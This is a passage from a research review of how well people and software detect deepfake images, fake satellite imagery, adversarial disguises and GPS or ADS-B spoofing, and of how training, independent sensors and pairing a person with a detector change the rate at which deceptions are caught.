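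*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies with 13,197 participants. On average, people judged 56.1% of the still images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference was statistically significant, but results varied widely between studies. In experiments designed to improve detection, accuracy reached 62.2%.

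An earlier review, *As good as chance* (2024), covered 56 papers with 86,155 participants and included text, audio and video. For images, it found an accuracy of 53%, with an interval from 42% to 65%, which is consistent with guessing. The two reviews reach different conclusions about whether people do better than chance, but both found average accuracy within about six points of it.

People also tend to err by accepting fakes as real. Stockner and colleagues found that participants judged real faces more accurately than fake ones. *As good as chance* estimated that people had a 39% chance of recognising a fake across all the media it covered. That is half the 78% hit rate that drone operators achieved for spoofing when they could compare a camera picture with a map.

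Accuracy varies widely between images. Bray (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, showed each participant 20 faces, some real and some generated. Overall accuracy was 62%, but it ranged from 85% on the easiest images to 30% on the hardest. For one image in five, most answers were wrong. Participants were about equally confident whether an image was easy or hard, so a commander could not use an analyst's confidence to decide which judgements to trust.

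People can do better than guessing on most images and still have modest overall accuracy. In Bray's study, at least half of the answers were right for four in five images, but overall accuracy was only 62%. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues at Microsoft, also reported 62% accuracy, in about 287,000 judgements from an online quiz. Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, reported a result that looks more encouraging: people could tell real images from fake ones better than by guessing in about five out of six cases. If "cases" means images, this is compatible with a modest average.

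Looking at an image for longer helps a little. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants judged portraits with 54% accuracy and needed more than ten seconds on average to do meaningfully better than chance. A drone crew following a moving vehicle may not have that much time, though an intelligence analyst often does.

### Fake satellite pictures

Military analysts are more likely to look at buildings and vehicles from above than at portraits. People have a lifetime's practice with faces and very little with aerial views, which should make fake satellite images harder to spot than fake portraits. But an aerial image has no single subject, so the software generating a fake has to make roads, roofs and fields fit together across the whole picture, which could make errors easier to find.

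Studies suggest that fake aerial images can be convincing. In *Evaluation of synthetic aerial imagery using unconditional generative adversarial networks*, Yates, Hart and colleagues (2022), one of whom worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, showed people pairs of images and found that synthetic ones could fool them. In a 2021 study of fake images that combined features of Tacoma, Seattle and Beijing, researchers wrote that it was "nearly impossible" to tell by eye whether an image was authentic, Defense One reported, though this was their impression rather than a measured error rate.

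The rarity of a military or industrial site offers little protection against faked images, even though software has few real examples to learn from. Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects*, adapted image generators to nuclear power plants using only 202 real pictures. They could also set the layout of an imaginary plant by first building it in a video-game engine. Online workers gave more than 30,000 ratings of how realistic the images looked and how well they matched the requested content. The researchers concluded that producing authentic-looking images of such sites was feasible. But the raters were not trained analysts, and they were not asked whether the images were genuine.

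A trained analyst who follows a particular power plant may also have years of earlier images and could request a new one from another satellite. If a new building appears in one company's image but not in another's from the same day, the analyst has a clue to the alteration without needing to spot flaws in the pixels. Tests with single images leave out this kind of check, so they probably understate how well an intelligence organisation could detect altered images when it has time.

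Software does better than people in some tests. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) reports a program that classified satellite images as real or generated with 95% accuracy. The tool in the 2021 study caught 94% of fakes, but its overall reliability was only 73% because it also rejected real images. If "reliability" means accuracy and half of the images were real, the tool rejected nearly half of the real ones. If fakes were rare, most warnings from even the program with 95% accuracy would be false, as with spoofing alerts.

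### People and software make different mistakes

The best argument for keeping a person involved is that people and image-recognition software are fooled by different things. Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a model turtle that a program took for a rifle, using a surface pattern designed to mislead the program from almost any angle. In 2019, Simen Thys and colleagues showed that a person could hide from a detection program by holding a printed colour patch at waist height, although anyone watching the same video would see a person holding a picture.

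Cruder disguises have also fooled automated detection. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre recounted a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a camera-equipped robot trained to detect people. Two turned somersaults, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight. Its program had learned to recognize people walking, whereas a human guard would have been suspicious of a moving box. The story comes from an official involved in the research, not from a published experiment.

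These programs are far behind the best models of 2026, which might well recognise a person in a box. In 2021, Robert Geirhos and colleagues had already found that the strongest models matched or beat people at recognising many kinds of distorted image. But people's mistakes still resembled each other's more than they resembled the models'. That finding supports human checking better than the Marines' test does, because it suggests a person can help without being more accurate than the software. A weapon may have to run a smaller program on its own computer, so weapons in the field may not improve as much as the best models do.

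Yates and colleagues noted that a newer image generator produced more realistic pictures than its predecessors, but that software could more easily identify them as fake. The software could therefore correct an analyst who mistook such a picture for a real one. An organisation would lose this benefit if it let analysts overrule the detector whenever a picture looked real to them.

Patterns designed to mislead machines can also influence people. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered images to mislead several programs, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations made people more likely to choose the wrong label. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that such alterations influenced people even when they could look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of a picture and had to say, for example, which looked more like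 a cat. They chose the version altered to look like a cat to a program more often than chance. This effect is much weaker than mistaking a turtle for a rifle, since participants didn't have to believe that the picture showed a cat. The influence of these alterations matters most for operators who get only a glimpse of an image.

An adversary who expects a person to check the image can design a disguise to fool people. The dummy tanks in Kosovo had the right shape to fool pilots and, in some cases, the right heat to fool an infrared sensor. A program trained on pictures of real tanks might well have classified them as tanks too. Adding a human check makes a printed patch designed to fool software much less useful to an attacker, provided the person sees the original image, but it protects far less against a convincing dummy tank.

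## What training and independent sensors change

Militaries, airlines and shipping companies can try to help operators catch more spoofed or manipulated data by training them or changing their equipment. Training can help only when operators have some clue that the data is wrong. An independent sensor can provide that clue, but someone still has to look at it and believe it. Few researchers have measured how much either approach helps against deception, and most of their experiments are small.

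### Airline crews who did not expect an attack

Eymoz, Geslain and colleagues (2023), in *Détermination du Besoin de Formation à la Cybersécurité pour les Pilotes*, tested pilots who did not know that the experiment concerned cyber-attacks. The French and Israeli civil aviation authorities, Israel's cyber agency and ASL Airlines France put eight two-pilot crews in a Boeing 737 simulator for a seemingly routine session, a cargo flight from Lyon to Bergamo. Every crew first took a computer course on the aircraft's rudder to disguise the experiment's purpose. Just before the flight, some crews also took a self-study course on cyber-threats to modern aircraft.

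The crews then faced five attacks. The table combines the results for all eight crews because the researchers published no separate counts for those with and without the cyber course.

| Attack | What the crew encountered | How the crews did |
|---|---|---|
| False altitude sent to the controller | The controller saw the aircraft 500 feet too low, while its three altimeters agreed with each other | Noticed and checked it, but the data did not allow a firm conclusion |
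| False weight message | A text message gave a weight without fuel 4.8 tonnes too low, which could lead to a dangerously slow landing | Noticed it, but responses varied |
| False fuel reading | The fuel gauges rose by 200 kg a minute, with no alarm | Did not clearly recognise or handle it |
| GPS drift on approach | The position drifted by about 100 metres a minute until an alarm appeared | Recognised the navigation problem and handled it |
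| False terrain warning | A "pull up" alarm sounded with the runway in sight | Recognised and handled it |

No crew worked out that it was under attack. One crew that had taken the course mentioned cyber-security once, which is the only published difference between the two groups. Nobody suggested an attack as a possible cause in the debriefings. With so few crews, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and reading a course alone is a weak form of training.

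Even so, the crews asked controllers for help, compared sources and considered alternatives, and the researchers judged that no attack put a flight in danger. Abandoning an approach because the navigation system looks unreliable still counts as catching the bad data.

Eymoz and colleagues found that the crews did best when an alarm sounded and there was a standard procedure to follow, as with the GPS drift and the terrain warning. Responses were less consistent when the crews learned of something unexpected from a controller or a message and the procedures were incomplete. The crews failed to handle only the false fuel reading, which came with neither an alarm nor a procedure.

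The result for GPS drift is weak evidence that pilots notice slow drift. The researchers chose a rate that they expected crews to miss until an alarm appeared about five minutes later. It appeared because the simulated navigation system reported that its position was becoming less certain. A spoofed receiver can report high accuracy throughout, so a crew might not get this alarm and would be in a situation closer to that of the pilots watching the fuel gauges.

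### Training air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers see much of their traffic through ADS-B, a radio broadcast in which each aircraft reports its own position. The broadcasts carry no proof of who sent them, so an attacker can imitate them. In *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* (2026), Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues tested a half-day course on such attacks with eight experienced Swedish controllers. Some simulated aircraft reported a false altitude, stood still in mid-air, turned without an instruction, appeared twice, used a wrong identification code or ignored the controller.

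Each controller completed three 25-minute runs, the first for practice. Before the second run, the controllers had a short briefing on the types of attack. Before the third, they watched an animated video about how the attacks would look. The average score rose from −391 in the second run to −199 in the third. Seven of the eight controllers improved, and one got slightly worse. The best score was about −8.

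To calculate these scores, the researchers gave a controller 100 points for correctly identifying an attack within a minute, and ten points fewer for each additional minute, down to a minimum of 50. They deducted 100 points for a wrong answer or for no answer within eight minutes. To adjust for difficulty, they multiplied each reward by one minus the detection rate for that type of attack, and each penalty by the detection rate, then divided the total by the number of attacks in the run.

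Suppose that controllers identify 80% of duplicate aircraft. A quick correct answer then earns 100 × 0.2 = 20 points and a miss costs 100 × 0.8 = 80, so the average is

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0

The average is also zero for any other detection rate, and slow answers lower it. If the detection rates came from these same eight controllers, as seems likely, even a group that identified every attack immediately would have averaged zero. The lack of positive scores therefore does not mean the controllers missed most of the attacks.

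The scores suggest that the controllers made many wrong reports. After the adjustment, a missed attack lost them at most 100 points, so an average of −391 per attack requires nearly four penalties for each attack, unless the published description of the scoring is incomplete. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from making fewer wrong reports rather than catching more attacks. Hagl and colleagues did not publish the hit and false-alarm rates, which would have settled the question.

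It is also unclear how much the video contributed, because no comparison group practised without it. The controllers were using an unfamiliar simulator, with typed commands instead of radio, and by the third run they had practised on it for 50 minutes. Hagl and colleagues attributed the gain to practice, the video or both. Random differences between runs may also have contributed, since the software chose at random which aircraft to attack.

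That chance was 30% for aircraft present at the start of a run and 40% for later arrivals, so attacks were far more common than in any real control room. One controller said it is hard to stay vigilant at work because such situations almost never happen.

### What kind of training helps

Telling people to check an automated system does not reliably stop them from following its wrong instructions. In the experiment that compared students working alone and in pairs, Skitka also varied what 144 students learned before using the automated monitor. Students told that they could check its instructions against the gauges and map followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions (64%). Those told that they must check followed 3.31 (55%), a difference that could be due to chance. A third group also learned about automation bias, including the errors it causes and how to avoid them, and followed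 2.59 (43%).

The lesson about automation bias had no effect on omission errors. This limits its value against spoofing, which often produces no message. Students who know about automation bias can question an instruction when it arrives, but without a message, nothing reminds them to check the gauges.

Traditional classroom training also failed to improve detection in a workplace study. *Inside the Fence* (Biros, George and Zmud, 2005) tested ways of making people alert to manipulated data in the computer systems they used for decisions. Warnings that the data might be poor improved detection. Adding training just before the task improved it further but also produced more false alarms. Even the best performers found only 25% of the manipulated data.

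People in these experiments did better when they received information close to the moment they needed it. Likewise, students who had just seen an aid fail became better at catching its next mistake. A controller's warning can help a pilot in the same way, but it may also make the pilot doubt a genuine signal. Long professional training may work differently. West Point cadets made fewer commission errors than civilians, though selection could explain the gap.

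Nobody knows how long any benefit lasts. The Swedish controllers took their last test on the day of the course. The French and Israeli researchers surveyed their pilots after the experiment, and 12 of the 16 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents said they were now more aware of how cyber-attacks affect flight safety, and more than 90% said they were more aware of the need to report them. The survey recorded only what pilots thought they had learned and did not test whether they would catch another false fuel reading.

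The closest evidence on how long training lasts comes from the Portuguese Navy. Castro, Conceição and Campaniço Cavaleiro (2022), in *PNT Resilience and the impact of satellite radio positioning disruptions*, put six bridge teams (42 people) through a simulated entry into Lisbon's harbour and spoofed their satellite navigation on the second leg. The two teams that navigated best had also completed a full training programme most recently. This is consistent with skills fading over time, but the researchers compared only six teams on many measures, so some measures would have matched the ranking by chance. The study also doesn't show whether the skills last three months or three years.

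Some crews now get regular practice from real interference. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) described jamming and spoofing as part of the "operational reality" for many flight crews. That experience may keep them alert, though mainly to obvious failures.

### Checking position by a second method

The Portuguese teams also provide the best evidence for routine position checks. Five of the six noticed the spoofing within three minutes, three of them immediately. The sixth took nine minutes, long enough for a ship moving at ten knots to travel almost three kilometres. The two best teams kept using the electronic chart but plotted their position on it from visual bearings of landmarks instead of GPS. In other teams, the chart operator often abandoned the chart.

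On average, the teams strayed further from their route during the interference, sometimes by several hundred yards more than before. Three of them, including the two best, stayed at least as close to it as they had with good GPS. A team entering harbour already has people assigned to take bearings, so an officer alone on watch at sea could not expect to do as well.

Knowing which instruments depended on GPS did not explain the difference. The navigation officers and chart operators in every team correctly identified the chart and AIS as using satellite navigation, yet some teams kept trusting both. Castro and colleagues could not explain this, but suggested that task demands or habit had kept people from using what they knew. A scheduled check may help because officers make it whether or not they suspect a problem.

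The check has to use a different source from the one being checked. On the Royal Majesty, the officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they copied the positions from the GPS receiver. Durieux and colleagues found that student pilots who spent more of their time looking at the main flight display took longer to notice a problem. This supports looking more widely, but only slightly, because time on that display accounted for less than 4% of the variation in how long they took.

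More frequent checks catch a drift earlier but take more of the officer's time. Suppose a radar fix takes three minutes and a spoofer moves the reported position by half a metre per second. An officer who takes a fix every 15 minutes spends a fifth of the watch on fixes, and the error can grow by 450 metres between them. A fix every five minutes reduces this to 150 metres but takes 60% of the watch. Equipment that compares radar with GPS automatically would save most of this time, provided the officer can trust the comparison.

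### Displays that show disagreement

Many bridges and cockpits already have the data needed to expose a false position, but show it on separate screens. A display could plot the GPS, radar and dead-reckoning positions on one chart and mark any gaps between them. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx recommended something similar in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), a philosophical article about why people defer to machines. They called for "defeaters", signals built into a system that alert the user when its output may be unreliable.

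No experiment described here compared crews who had such a display with crews who did not, so its effect on the catch rate is unknown. The closest is a test of a ship display that shows the vessel's position, speed, engine and rudder settings beside a diagram of traffic on its computer network. In *Enhancing maritime cyber situational awareness*, Axon and colleagues (2025) showed it to 14 students and asked them to click when they saw an attack. After a short training session, all 14 caught the simulated GNSS spoofing, in 3.5 seconds on average. They also caught every instance of four other attacks, though about one in eight of their reports was false.

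This near-perfect result is weak evidence of how ships' officers would perform. The students had nothing else to do and knew that attacks were coming. The spoofing also copied the Black Sea incident in which ships appeared to be at an airport, and an ordinary chart might have revealed that false position just as quickly. The few students tested before training also caught every attack they saw, although they often could not explain it.

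The students took longest to notice jamming, about seven seconds, because they had to realise that data had stopped arriving. One clue was that the ship's position had frozen while its speed and throttle showed it was still moving. If a display flagged this contradiction, the crew would not have to notice the missing updates themselves. However, two consultants who work with shipping companies doubted that ordinary crew members would care about the tool or understand it.

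### Prompts to give a reason

A prompt can interrupt an operator who is about to accept a machine's output out of habit, but the simplest kind does not seem to work. In Skitka's training experiment, half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the monitor, and they made as many errors as the other crews.

A stronger prompt would make the operator state a reason before going on, such as which other source confirms the position. Jovchevski and colleagues proposed "reflection machines", programs that ask why a recommendation is right and what else might explain the data. They argued that people are less likely to trust blindly when given questions instead of answers. But they presented no measurement of how many errors such a program prevents, and none exists for spoofing. They also accepted that using one takes time, which rules it out for decisions an operator must make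 in seconds, and that people may learn to type in a reason without thinking.

Research on accountability gives some indirect support, since someone who has to give a reason is also answerable for it. In an experiment that Skitka and others published in 2000, people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. But Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect when they told airline pilots that they would be accountable. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

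Another measure is to have the machine display the reasons for its output, but this can backfire. Jovchevski and colleagues cited a 2023 study by Mor Vered and others in which explanations sometimes made people more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. In spoofing, the navigation computer could correctly show that it is using GPS because the signal is strong and the reported error is small, which would make the officer more confident in a false position.

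### Authenticated signals

Engineers can also stop some false data before it reaches the operator. An authenticated satellite signal carries a code that the receiver can check and that is hard to forge. In the talk *Resilient Positioning, Navigation and Timing*, Kuusniemi (November 2025) included authentication among the emerging remedies for attacks on satellite navigation.

If a GPS receiver uses authentication to reject a forged signal and has no genuine one, the crew sees that GPS has failed. Authentication would then turn a hidden deception into something like jamming, which crews notice easily. However, it does not by itself prevent someone from rebroadcasting genuine signals with a delay, and it does not help detect a decoy or a misaligned radar. The evidence reviewed here includes no published measurement of how much authentication raises the share of deceptions that crews catch.

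### Combining a person with a detector

Most organisations would use an automatic detector alongside a human operator. If either can raise the alarm, the pair misses a deception only when both miss it:

joint miss rate = detector's miss rate × person's miss rate among the cases the detector missed

Suppose the detector misses 10% of deceptions and the operator misses 30% of those. Together they miss 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%. But if the operator relies on the same GPS feed as the detector, a false signal good enough to fool one will usually fool the other. If the operator misses 90% of what the detector missed, the joint miss rate falls only from 10% to 9%.

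The main argument for an independent sensor is that it can reduce joint misses more than a better detector would. Cutting the detector's miss rate from 10% to 5% would reduce the share of cases that both the detector and the operator miss from 9% to 4.5%. If the detector stayed the same but the operator had a separate source and missed only 30% of the cases the detector missed, that share would fall to 3%.

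A detector can also make the operator less attentive. In Skitka's study, the monitor missed 6% of events and its users missed 41% of those, which gives a joint miss rate of about 2.4%. If the users had missed only 3%, like the students without a monitor, the joint rate would have been about 0.2%. A buyer who tests the detector and the operator separately and multiplies their miss rates could therefore greatly overestimate the protection they provide together. The operator's miss rate has to come from a test with the detector switched on.

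The formula also assumes that somebody acts on every correct alarm. Skitka's students responded correctly to only about 83 of the 88 events that the monitor reported correctly, so the true failure rate was higher than the joint miss rate.

Letting either one raise the alarm produces more false alarms as well. If the detector wrongly rejects 2% of genuine data and the operator independently rejects 5%, together they reject

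1 − (0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9%

An organisation could instead require the operator and the detector to agree, which would cut false alarms to 0.1%. But if the operator catches 70% of deceptions whether or not the detector does, the pair would catch only 63% (0.9 × 0.7), fewer than either would alone.

### The price of more suspicion

Extra checks take attention from other work, and the experiments seldom measured the effect on it. The Swedish study left out how well controllers directed traffic, so it cannot show whether spotting attacks made them worse at keeping aircraft apart. In the two best Portuguese teams, the navigation officers reported a considerably higher mental workload than those in other teams. They coped with it during a short exercise, but might not through a long night watch.

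Training can also lead people to mistake ordinary faults for attacks. Eymoz and colleagues warned that because cyber-attacks are so unlikely, pilots trained to expect them might wrongly blame one for an ambiguous fault. A rising fuel reading, for example, is much more likely to come from a bad sensor than from an intruder. Teaching crews to stop relying on a doubtful gauge, whatever the cause, avoids some of this risk.

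Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on what operators do when they distrust the data. Suppose that training raises the hit rate from 50% to 75% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%, and that one journey in 1,000 involves spoofing. Over 10,000 journeys, crews would catch two or three more deceptions and reject good data about 200 more times, or about 80 times for each extra catch. If rejecting the data means fixing a ship's position by radar, 80 needless fixes are worth making to avoid a grounding. If it means breaking off an aircraft's landing, 80 needless go-arounds would be much harder to justify.
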